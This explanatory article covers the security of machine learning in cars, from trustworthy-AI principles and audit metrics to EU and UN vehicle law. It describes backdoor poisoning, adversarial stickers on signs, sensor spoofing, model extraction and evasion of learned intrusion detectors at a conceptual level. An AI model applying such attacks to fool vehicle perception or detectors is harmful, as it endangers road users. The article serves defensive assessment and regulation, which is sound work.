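# Trustworthy AI principles and the security of machine learning in vehicles

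## What does machine learning do in a vehicle, and how can it be attacked?

The security of machine learning in vehicles is a field of engineering and regulation that deals with deliberate attempts to make a car's machine-learning software fail. Cars use this software to recognise signs and pedestrians, predict how other traffic will move, plan a path and detect intruders on their internal networks. Governments and standards bodies have also drawn up principles of trustworthy AI, which list properties an AI system should have, such as robustness, security, transparency and human oversight. These principles are unusually hard to uphold in driving because a wrong output can injure someone within a second or two.

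### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into a prediction using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For a traffic-sign recogniser, the input is a camera image and the prediction is a label such as "stop". Developers collect thousands of images that people have labelled. A training algorithm runs them through the model, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. The developers then test the model on images not used in training. Other models learn from unlabelled records of normal data, or by trial and error in a simulator. In all these cases, nobody writes explicit rules for the predictions, such as what counts as a stop sign, so a reviewer has no such rules to check. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence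 in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Dede, Naydenov and colleagues attributed part of the vulnerability of deep neural networks to the fact that engineers build them by practical skill, with few theoretical guarantees about how they will behave.

### Where vehicles use it

Driving software has traditionally run as a chain of perception, planning and control, and machine learning first became established in perception. Cameras supply colour images, and LiDAR, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses, supplies a three-dimensional cloud of points. Neural networks find the objects in these data, label them and track them between frames. Sensors vary considerably between manufacturers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey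 of attacks on vehicle vision, lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla, and 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system. An attack on a camera therefore has different consequences in the two cars.

Prediction models estimate where each tracked object will go next. Planning covers the route, the choice of manoeuvre and the exact trajectory through traffic. Shortest-path algorithms can find the route with little need for learning, but the other two tasks are harder, and researchers have trained models for both. In 2021, Dede and colleagues judged learned trajectory planners too immature for commercial cars, largely because developers could not ensure that a model had properly learnt the safety rules.

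That judgement is now out of date. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models, describes a move from separate modules to end-to-end systems, in which developers train perception and planning together. It also reports that most earlier studies attacked one module in isolation, and that few researchers had tested end-to-end systems in a closed loop, where each action of the car changes what its sensors record next. In a closed loop, a misread sign may matter little if the next frames correct it, but it may matter a great deal if the car has already begun to swerve.

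Two other uses of machine learning in vehicles attract less attention. Driver-monitoring systems estimate fatigue from signs such as blinking or heart rate, and sound an alarm. Intrusion detection systems (IDS) monitor the CAN bus, the network over which most of a car's control units exchange short messages, and flag traffic that looks suspicious. An IDS that uses machine learning can itself be attacked. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, records that researchers have already evaded learned detectors on computer networks.

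### Assisting a driver and replacing one

The effect of fooling a model depends on whether a person or the system is driving. Advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) keep a car in its lane or brake before a collision while a human driver stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task under stated conditions. The industry standard SAE J3016 grades automation from level 0 to level 5, with ADAS functions at level 2 or below and ADS at levels 3 to 5. At level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the system needs no human help within its permitted conditions, such as certain roads, and at level 5 it has no such limits.

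Regulators now make the same distinction between assisted and automated driving. The first global rules for ADS, adopted by a UN forum in June 2026, do not cover assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, under the January draft, an active ADS performs the full tactical and operational functions of driving.

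The difference between an ADAS and an ADS matters for security because an attentive driver can overrule an ADAS that has misread a sign, while an ADS has to detect the error itself or operate safely despite it. Drivers are a less reliable safeguard than this suggests, though. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) describes crashes of level-2 cars, with no attacker involved, in which drivers may have relied too heavily on the automation and could not take back control in time.

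### Attacks by stage of the model's life

Research on these attacks began in 2004 with spam filters. It spread quickly after 2014, when researchers showed that slightly altered images could cause neural networks to misidentify objects. Dede and colleagues reviewed this work as it applies to cars. They separated intentional threats from unintentional ones, such as bias or poor coverage of rare situations, and divided the main attacks on models into poisoning and evasion.

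A poisoning attack corrupts a model through its training data or pre-trained parts. One variety plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular sticker.

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model. For a model *f* and an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, small or confined to one patch, such that *f(x + δ) ≠ y*. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The search commonly uses the same mathematics as training, but adjusts the pixels to increase the error instead of adjusting the parameters to reduce it. In one example that Dede and colleagues reproduce, a model classifies a photograph of a school bus as guacamole with 98% confidence after changes too faint to notice. The attack is harder on a real road, because distance, light and the camera's processing disturb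 the adversarial pattern.

Other attacks on a finished model reveal information about the model or its training data. An attacker can send many queries and use the recorded answers to build a working copy of the model (model extraction) or find out whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference). Copying the model does not directly affect how the car drives, but the attacker can use the copy to practise attacks.

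Attackers can also interfere with the sensors, before the data reaches the model. A camera filming a sign altered with stickers records the scene accurately, and the model misreads it. Spoofing makes the sensor itself record something false, for example by using a laser to add points to a LiDAR cloud or a transmitter to imitate satellite-navigation signals. Jamming and blinding leave the model without usable data. The distinction between these attacks and evasion is not strict, and Gupta and Passerone classify spoofed objects and laser interference as evasion.

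Their survey sorts the field by "attack surface", the part of the system the attacker touches. They mapped sixteen known points of attack on biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, onto a vehicle's vision system and arrived at three surfaces and eight kinds of attack.

| Surface | Attack | What the attacker does | Typical access | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoning | Inserts, deletes or relabels training data | Privileged access to the data pipeline | Wrong outputs |
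| Data | Exfiltration | Steals training data, weights or algorithms | An insider, malware or poorly protected storage | Lost secrets |
| Model | Extraction | Copies the model's behaviour or parameters | Repeated remote queries | Lost secrets |
| Model | Logic corruption | Changes parameters or plants a backdoor | Privileged access to the model pipeline | Wrong outputs, sometimes on demand |
| Model | Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Repeated remote queries | Lost privacy |
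| Model | Side-channel attack | Infers the model's design from timing, power use or emissions | Often sustained closeness to the hardware | Lost secrets |
| Input | Evasion | Alters signs, objects or sensor signals | Often only a line of sight | Wrong outputs |
| Input | Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts and changes data between components | An exposed communication interface | Wrong outputs and lost secrets |

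Gupta and Passerone conclude that the input surface is the most exposed in practice, since a printed patch or a light source is cheap and needs no access to the model. They base this ranking on the access and skill each attack requires, not on a count of incidents.

The risk from an attack also depends on how much damage it could do, not just how easy it is. Dede and colleagues rated how far each of five hypothetical attacks would spread. They gave an altered road marking or sign a low rating because it affects only the cars that pass it. They gave malicious model software sent from a manufacturer's compromised update server a high rating because it could reach a whole fleet at once. The attack that almost anyone could try is therefore not the one that could do the most damage, and defending against altered signs does not protect the update server.

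The same team also attacked its own sign recogniser, using street scenes from a German dataset. Faint changes across a whole image made the model report more than 100 signs where there were two, which could overwhelm the system or hide the real signs. A sticker-like patch made it label a "keep right" sign as "priority road". Both experiments altered stored images and involved no moving car, so they don't establish how often such attacks work on the road, which is harder to determine.

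### What the attacker knows

The other way to classify attacks is by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between these, for instance when the attacker knows the type of network but not its parameters.

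White-box tests show how a system performs against the worst-case adversary, which is why Vassilev and colleagues consider them useful even though few real criminals will have a manufacturer's model files. Their definition also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. These test a defence harder than attacks designed without that knowledge.

Keeping a model secret protects it less than one would expect. An attacker can train a substitute model and craft adversarial examples against it, and these often work on the real target too, a property called transferability. Other black-box methods query the target itself and refine the input using the confidence scores it returns, or only its final label.

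### Random faults and chosen inputs

The difference between random faults and faults that someone deliberately looks for is central to this subject. Random faults occur at a rate that engineers can measure, design for and check against repairs. For example, a connector might corrode in one car in 100,000 each year. Engineers can treat a model's ordinary mistakes in a similar way, as long as the test images resemble the roads where the cars will drive. If a recogniser misreads one stop-sign image in 10,000 during testing, that figure gives a fair idea of how many misreadings to expect in everyday traffic.

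A test score estimates how probable *f(x) ≠ y* is when *x* comes from ordinary traffic, so it gives almost no idea of how a model will perform against an attacker. An attacker searches for an image that the model gets wrong, rather than drawing one at random, and puts it up at a junction, where it may fool every passing car that runs the same model. Security depends on whether the attacker can find any permitted *δ* for which *f(x + δ) ≠ y*, and a model with a very good test score can still be easy to attack in this way. The frequency of attacks also changes with motive, cost and publicity, so a rate of zero last year is little guide to the rate after someone publishes a working pattern.

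Dede and colleagues observe that the same technical weaknesses underlie intentional and unintentional failures, so work on one tends to help with the other. In 2020 a car in Taiwan drove into an overturned truck, and preliminary studies cited by the JRC suggest that the car's cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the scene. This failure was unintentional, but an attacker who understood it might try to reproduce it.

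A single stop sign is enough to separate the terms that people in this field most often run together.

*Accuracy* is the share of ordinary stop-sign images that the model labels correctly. It is an average over whatever images the testers chose.

*Robustness* is how well the model keeps giving the correct label when the image changes, whether by accident, such as snow covering half the sign, or by design, such as someone adding a sticker. JRC researchers placed one sticker on a "Stop" sign, and their recognition system classified the sign as "End-of-speed-limit". This shows that such a sticker can exist for that system, but it doesn't measure how often cars in general would fail.

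*Safety* concerns harm to people. A car may misread the sign and still stop because its digital map records the junction. It may also read the sign correctly but hit a cyclist because its planner misjudged the gap.

*Security* is protection against people who deliberately try to make the system fail or leak information, by any route. The sticker is one route, but an attacker could also replace the recognition software through the update server, so a model that resists every sticker would not by itself make the car secure.

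*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. JRC uses the word more narrowly, for systems that human supervisors can audit and understand. In the broader sense, assurance needs a requirement precise enough to test. "The sign recogniser is secure" is too vague, but evidence could support or refute the claim that, in daylight and between 5 and 50 metres, no sticker covering less than a tenth of a stop sign changes the label the recogniser gives it. A trial of a few hundred stickers would support that claim only to the extent that the testers had searched as hard as a real attacker would.

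An assurance case is a structured argument in which engineers set out a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects the two. It is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. The UN rules of June 2026 are based on this approach. They require manufacturers to demonstrate the safety of their automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

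## What do trustworthy AI principles ask of a vehicle?

An assurance case starts from a requirement, and many of the requirements for AI in cars come from a few statements of principle that governments and expert groups have issued since 2019. These statements all call for robustness and security, but none specifies how robust or secure a vehicle has to be.

### The main statements of principle

Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The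 group published a draft of the guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version in April 2019.

Security belongs to the second requirement, under which a system should be resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. The experts attached a list of questions to the guidelines, let organisations try it in the second half of 2019, and released a revised version in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI).

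Developers fill in ALTAI themselves. Six of its 21 main questions on robustness and safety deal with security. They cover whether an attack could endanger people, whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate, which attacks threaten it, what protects it over its lifetime, whether anyone has tried to break into it, and how long it will receive security updates. A developer could answer all six truthfully without measuring how the model behaves under attack. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes the experts as saying that completing the pilot version "is not evidence of legal compliance". Users also have to adapt the questions to their own system.

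The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, adopted its own five AI principles in May 2019. Principle 1.4 of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for AI systems that are robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", and that do not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. Putting a sticker on a stop sign to mislead a vehicle is arguably foreseeable misuse, since researchers have published the method, but the principle includes no guidance on when the resulting risk would be unreasonable. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves in unwanted ways.

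The US institute NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats robustness and security separately, whereas the EU guidelines put them together. Robustness, meaning good performance under varied circumstances, comes under "valid and reliable". "Secure and resilient" covers concerns such as adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data. The framework leaves organisations to choose their own metrics and decide how much risk to tolerate.

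### Conduct and properties

The OECD's principles are for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", where "responsible" describes the conduct expected of organisations and "trustworthy" describes the properties of a system. The wording of the principles largely follows this division. The transparency principle is addressed to "AI actors", the people and organisations that build, deploy or run a system, while the robustness principle begins with the systems themselves. NIST's framework similarly sets out four functions for organisations to carry out (govern, map, measure and manage) alongside its seven characteristics.

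A carmaker can behave responsibly and still sell a car that is easy to fool. It might hire people to attack its sign recogniser, disclose the flaws they find and fix them promptly, yet the recogniser may still fail against a new sticker attack. Another carmaker's recogniser might resist every known sticker attack, but if the firm kept no test records, nobody outside it would have good reason to believe this. A developer's conduct is easier to document than the properties of its system, which affects how developers answer a checklist.

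### An emergency brake goes through the checklist

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applies ALTAI to SMIRK, an open-source research prototype of a driver-assistance function that brakes for pedestrians. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network, and the car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian. A supervising component, the "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

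Two of the eight authors drafted answers from ALTAI and the project's documents. Two researchers revised the draft with ethics explicitly in mind, and four engineers from the company Infotiv then assessed it from an industry perspective. They answered on behalf of an invented parts supplier, "Company X", and imagined four versions of the product, from a minimal one trained only on simulated images to a connected fleet that retrains its networks every night. Because the answers describe an invented company's plans, we can use them to judge whether the questions suit a driver-assistance function, but not how secure SMIRK is.

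Most of the questions suited the emergency brake, and the exceptions mainly concerned contact with people. The team set aside the questions about emotional attachment and about mistaking the system for a human, because the brake does not converse. Accessible controls were the carmaker's responsibility because it designs the dashboard. The team also dropped the whole requirement on society and the environment, which it considered too broad for a supplier of one component. It dropped the question on redress because the driver remains ultimately responsible, but that reason would not hold for an ADS.

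All 21 questions on robustness and safety applied, but the answers on security rested largely on certification. Company X would have SMIRK certified under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering, and the team argued that this would cover ALTAI's questions on penetration testing. The plan includes outside audits for data poisoning and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). It does not mention evasion, such as using a printed pattern to make the network see a pedestrian who is not there, so this might go unchecked. Yet the team's own hazard analysis had ranked false braking above missed pedestrians. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but sudden braking for no reason may cause a rear-end collision.

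Borg and colleagues concluded that appropriate safety and security certification would be enough to satisfy ALTAI. This is a fair reading of the checklist, but it also shows the checklist's main weakness, because a certificate of sound engineering does not show how often an attacker can fool the detector. They recommended separate versions of ALTAI for different stages of development and for particular industries, and a reorganisation to remove overlapping questions. For the industry versions, they pointed to the general safety standard IEC 61508, which has branched into industry-specific standards.

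### From a checklist to an audit

In their JRC report *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) applied ALTAI to the car as a single system, although many models interact inside it. Assessing each model separately would have captured more detail, but they judged it less feasible. They gave each criterion a code and rated it as critical in the short term, important in the medium term or relevant in the long term.

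On security, they concluded that complete protection is impossible and that users should learn to react when an attack succeeds. This advice is of limited use to a passenger in a level-4 car, which may have no controls. They were also wary of test results, because manufacturers who know the test conditions in advance can tune a car to them, leaving its performance in real traffic unknown. A short follow-up, the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), describes metrics and thresholds for a whole vehicle as an unsolved problem and notes that existing safety tests have no scenarios for human oversight, transparency or fairness.

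*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness. It draws on a workshop with 21 academics, after which a smaller group studied each topic in depth. The paper offers expert opinion without new experiments, but it makes the most concrete proposal in this group of studies, an outline of a security audit for AI components. The auditor would review the model's design, attack the model as part of the system it belongs to, and test whether its defences hold.

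The audit compares two figures. Benign accuracy is the ordinary test score, with no attacker, and adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under attack. For an evasion attack on *n* images, where *δᵢ* is the change that the auditor's attack found for image *xᵢ* with correct label *yᵢ*:

adversarial accuracy = (number of images for which *f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ*) / *n*, with every *δᵢ* no larger than a budget *ε*

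The size of *δᵢ* depends on the norm the auditor uses to measure it. The *L₀* norm counts how many pixels have changed, which suits graffiti and stickers. The *L∞* norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, which suits faint noise spread over the whole image. Suppose a recogniser labels 990 of 1,000 sign images correctly without an attack and 600 with one. Its adversarial accuracy is 60%, but only for that attack, norm and budget. A better search might lower the figure to 20% without any change to the model, so 60% is an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst permitted changes.

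Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no scientific consensus on which norms represent a realistic attacker on a car. LiDAR needs different norms because the attacker adds a solid object to the scene. They recommend two checks on the audit itself. The attack should succeed more often as the perturbation budget grows, and very large changes should reduce the model to guessing. If either check fails, the auditor should suspect a flaw in the attack before concluding that the model is robust. There are no comparable guidelines for backdoor or privacy tests.

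Auditing each model separately is not enough, since good results for every model do not guarantee a good result for the car. The group found little research on auditing several AI components together. It suggested testing each model alone and then in combination, or testing the whole system first and examining individual components only if the system fails.

They also graded how close each known attack has come to real traffic, on a four-level scale. At level I, researchers have shown a weakness in an algorithm used in cars, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. Level II covers driving tasks, level III test vehicles or similar testbeds, and level IV cars on the road. Most of the attacks they list are at level II. They believe the road incidents on their list were probably accidental.

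### From principle to measurement

Based on these studies, the table below lists for each principle a property that engineers could build, a practice that supports it and something a tester could measure. A cell is marked "Empty" where the studies contain nothing usable.

| Principle | Technical property | Practice | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against evasion | Correct recognition despite altered inputs | Attacks by an independent auditor with access to the model | Adversarial accuracy for a stated norm and budget |
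| Security against backdoors | No hidden trigger in the model | Data cleaning before training, several detection methods afterwards | Empty |
| Accuracy of each model | Few missed pedestrians and few false alarms | Testing by people outside the development team | Miss rate and false-alarm rate |
| Accuracy of the whole vehicle | Correct behaviour across all driving tasks | Simulation, track tests and road tests | Empty |
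| Fallback | A low-risk state after a failure | Trials with deliberate faults | Share of trials that end in that state |
| Human oversight | A driver who knows the system's status and can take over | Status display, take-over requests, training | Reaction time after a request |
| Privacy | No way to recover personal data from the model | Anonymised faces, encryption, limits on queries | Success rate of known inference attacks |
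| Traceability | A link from each decision to its sensor data and model version | Logging and version control | Share of logged decisions that engineers can reproduce |
| Explainability | Explanations that match what the model computed | Separate explanations for drivers and investigators | Empty |
| Fairness | Equally reliable detection of all road users | Test images labelled by age, sex and skin tone | Difference in miss rate between groups |
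| Accountability | Empty | External audits and a channel for reporting flaws | Empty |
| Social and environmental well-being | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The empty cells have different causes. An auditor who looks for a backdoor does not know the trigger, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the model has none. Explainability has no standard method of evaluation. Accountability describes organisations, so no property of the model corresponds to it. Well-being is too broad for a component supplier to measure, though a city that licenses robotaxis could measure their effect on traffic and emissions.

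Fairness has become easier to measure. Early studies found that pedestrian detectors performed differently depending on a person's age, sex and skin tone, but most image datasets lacked the labels needed to check this. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a later project that added more than 140,000 such labels to widely used datasets.

Even the cells that contain a measurement have no pass mark, so an auditor can report an adversarial accuracy of 60% but can't use the principles to judge whether that is good enough for a car that has to stop at junctions.

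### Where the principles conflict

Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect the requirements to conflict, and they want developers to acknowledge each trade-off and assess the risk it poses to people's rights. Several of these conflicts involve security.

**Openness and secrecy.** SMIRK's code is open, so anyone can examine it for flaws, but an attacker would also know much of its design. Test methods raise a similar problem. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, announces its procedures in advance so that manufacturers can design for them. For security audits, Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend keeping the tests secret, because developers would otherwise tune their models to pass. They would also give an independent auditor confidential access to the model. The public then has to trust the auditor, and manufacturers worry about their trade secrets, which the Joint Research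 Centre called a major challenge. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the claim, the assumed attacker and the result, and withhold only the specific test patterns.

The four imagined versions of SMIRK show how logging can conflict with privacy. The simplest was trained on simulated images and has no network connection, so it raises no privacy concerns, but it also keeps no record that engineers could use to learn why it braked. The connected versions store camera images, radar data and the system's decisions, which makes an investigation possible. They also record the faces of passers-by, whose consent a carmaker can't realistically obtain. Company X would anonymise the faces automatically. That helps, but Fernández Llorca and Gómez add that anonymisation must preserve the information about people that the driving models need, which might include where a pedestrian is looking.

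Recording less data can make incidents harder to explain. Event data recorders save data when something such as an airbag triggers them. Regulators have also proposed an always-on recorder that logs how the driver and the system interact. Fernández Llorca and colleagues doubt that these two recorders together would capture enough to explain a collision or near miss with a pedestrian. A deliberate attack would probably be even harder to reconstruct.

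The OECD wants people to be able to override a misbehaving system. For a driverless fleet, that may mean a remote stop command, which gives attackers another target.

Fixing a vehicle's security flaws quickly can conflict with testing its behaviour thoroughly. When researchers publish a new adversarial sticker, the vehicle's neural network needs a quick update. But retraining it on pictures of the sticker can change how it responds to everything else, including children in the rain. Fernández Llorca and Gómez say that any substantial change to an AI component may require new tests, during which the fleet keeps driving with a known weakness.

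**Caution and misuse.** A pedestrian who knows that an automated car will always stop can step out in front of it at will. This may delay the passengers repeatedly, even though nobody has hacked the car and it is following the principle of preventing harm.

### Are principles enough?

The best-known criticism of such principles is the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Mittelstadt noticed that AI ethics was converging on principles much like those of medical ethics, and argued that they would not work in the same way. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have standards of good practice developed over a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into decisions, and legal and professional bodies that can hold them to account. Mittelstadt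 argued that AI developers lacked all of these. Agreement on a word like "fairness" can therefore hide deep disagreement about what to do.

This criticism applies only partly to car engineering. Carmakers already answer to approval authorities and courts and must follow product-recall rules, and their engineers have a long tradition of safety standards. The criticism applies more to the lack of shared aims, since a supplier of emergency brakes has a contract with the carmaker and not with the pedestrian. It applies most to the lack of proven methods, as the empty cells in the table suggest.

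Defenders of the principles usually say they were meant to set the agenda for standards and laws, not to guarantee anything by themselves, and there is good evidence that they have set that agenda. According to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the requirements in the proposed EU AI Act came from a subset of the expert group's seven. *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* (Connected Automated Driving, 2023) reports that a European research project, AI4CCAM, based its method for automated mobility on the expert group's guidelines and the JRC's vehicle report. According to the European mobility partnership CCAM, another project, AITHENA, has turned the principles into checklists and into "cards" that document a dataset's or model's origin, intended use, limits and performance. These examples show that the principles have influenced documents, but they don't yet show that a car built under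 these methods is harder to attack.

Studies of practitioners suggest that companies have not yet fully put the principles into practice. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, not specifically carmakers, for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite later research in which many practitioners regarded adversarial examples as more of a performance issue than a security problem. That view is understandable, because the same research found that conventional software vulnerabilities were more common in practice. But it can lead a company to assign the problem to the team responsible for average accuracy, whose usual tests do not include attacks.

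## Which of these principles are binding law for vehicles?

The principles are voluntary. Carmakers are legally required to follow only the parts that legislators have written into vehicle law, and those parts do not yet include most of what the principles say about attacks on AI.

In Europe, vehicle law works mainly through type approval. Before selling a new model, the manufacturer gives a national approval authority documents and a sample vehicle. The authority, or a test organisation it appoints, examines both. If the model passes, the manufacturer may sell any number of cars built to that design, and the authority inspects production every few years. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

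Many of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where several dozen governments negotiate under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum works under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, countries that apply a UN Regulation accept one another's approvals. Under the 1998 treaty, a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a shared text that each government may put into national law, so it also suits countries without type approval. The EU has built UN Regulations into its own system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

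### Where the AI Act stops

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI, is the binding text closest to the principles. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. However, it does not bind carmakers directly, even for a system such as a car's pedestrian detector.

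The reason lies in how the Act sorts products. Its Annex I lists EU product-safety laws in two sections. Section A covers products such as toys and lifts, to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. Section B covers products with their own approval systems, including cars, aircraft and trains. Article 2(2) sets out what applies to high-risk AI in Section B products, and its current wording comes from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also known as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Only these provisions apply in full:

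- Article 6(1), which determines whether a system counts as high-risk;
- Article 60a, which lets member states permit tests in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, which amend other EU laws and deal with transition and review.

Articles 57 to 59, on supervised trial schemes, apply only where the vehicle laws already include the high-risk requirements. Article 15 is not on the list of articles that apply to vehicles. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus adjusted this restriction but did not introduce it.

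Article 15 can still affect cars indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 add a sentence to each of the EU's two main vehicle-approval laws. It requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes further rules under those laws on AI that serves as a safety component. The duty falls on the Commission, and "take into account" leaves it a good deal of freedom. It could copy the wording on adversarial examples into a vehicle rule, or decide that existing cybersecurity rules are enough. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that this route carries over only the requirements for the systems themselves, not the Act's separate obligations for the companies that provide them, such as running a quality management system.

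On 2 August 2028, the rule that classifies a car's AI as high-risk will start to apply, but the duties that normally follow will not, because Article 2(2) excludes products in Section B of Annex I from those requirements. Some trade summaries suggest otherwise. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, lists that date as when high-risk obligations take effect for AI in products such as vehicle safety components. The mistake is easy to make because the Omnibus gives the date for high-risk systems under Annex I without distinguishing between its two sections. The more important date for cars was 27 July 2026, when Articles 102 to 110 began to apply. The Commission's duty began with them, though they set no deadline for new vehicle rules.

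It is too early to tell how the Commission will use its freedom. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dates from 3 March 2026, almost five months before the duty began. The next amendment should therefore show how much of Article 15 the Commission wants to apply to cars.

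The Omnibus also limits which systems the duty covers. AI used solely for convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A pedestrian detector is clearly a safety component, but a model that learns the driver's preferred cabin temperature is not.

Under Article 60a, a member state may let a manufacturer test a Section B product in real-world conditions to check whether its AI meets Articles 8 to 15. The state must notify the Commission of its testing framework, and the manufacturer must agree a test plan with the authorities. A carmaker could use this to test its sign recogniser against Article 15 before any vehicle rule requires it to, although it would still have to work out what an "appropriate" level of robustness is.

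### Regulation 155 and the altered stop sign

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. Under the EU timetable in Zastrow (2021), it applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to new registrations from July 2024. In Great Britain, it applies to new types of complete vehicles from 1 June 2026, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

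UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) describes a two-stage approval process. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, assess and treat risks. These processes must cover development, production and the years until the last car of that type is no longer in use. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate.

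The manufacturer then applies for approval of the vehicle type. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test those protections. The authority checks most of this on paper. It must also test an actual vehicle for a sample of risks, focusing on the high ones, to verify that the manufacturer has installed the measures it documented. The manufacturer is mainly responsible for finding out how well those measures work, through "appropriate and sufficient testing", a phrase UNECE does not define. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and confirms that its protections are still effective.

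A manufacturer might apply for approval of a car whose recogniser misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it. An annex to the regulation lists about 30 kinds of threat that every risk assessment must consider, and none mentions machine learning. Several would still cover a poisoned model, including manipulation of software before an update, a supplier's part engineered to enable an attack, and abuse of privileges by staff with server access.

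Evasion fits the regulation much less well. The nearest entry covers manipulating the information that a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The remedy listed for physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't help against a sticker on a road sign because the attacker never touches the car. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer could argue that an altered road sign is not such a threat.

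However, the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk". Researchers have published sticker attacks on sign recognisers for years, so it would be hard to call the risk irrelevant. A demanding authority could refuse approval if the risk assessment ignored these attacks, but a less demanding one might never ask about them. Either way, the car could gain approval without anyone measuring the recogniser's adversarial accuracy.

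The annex is more explicit about the CAN bus. It lists malicious internal messages as a threat, and measures to detect them "should be considered". The manufacturer must also have a means of detecting and preventing attacks on the vehicle type. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to install an IDS, but the regulation sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms.

The monitoring duty lasts as long as the cars do, so it may continue after the manufacturer has shut down. In May 2026, Germany asked what should happen when a manufacturer shuts down and can no longer look after its vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. A model that nobody updates stays vulnerable to attacks that researchers publish later.

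### When an update changes the approved car

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). Like Regulation 155, it has two stages: an audit of the manufacturer's update management system and a separate assessment of the vehicle type. According to *UNECE R156*, by the software company itemis, the manufacturer must have up-to-date proof of the software version on each vehicle type and be able to show whether a new version changes anything the approval covers.

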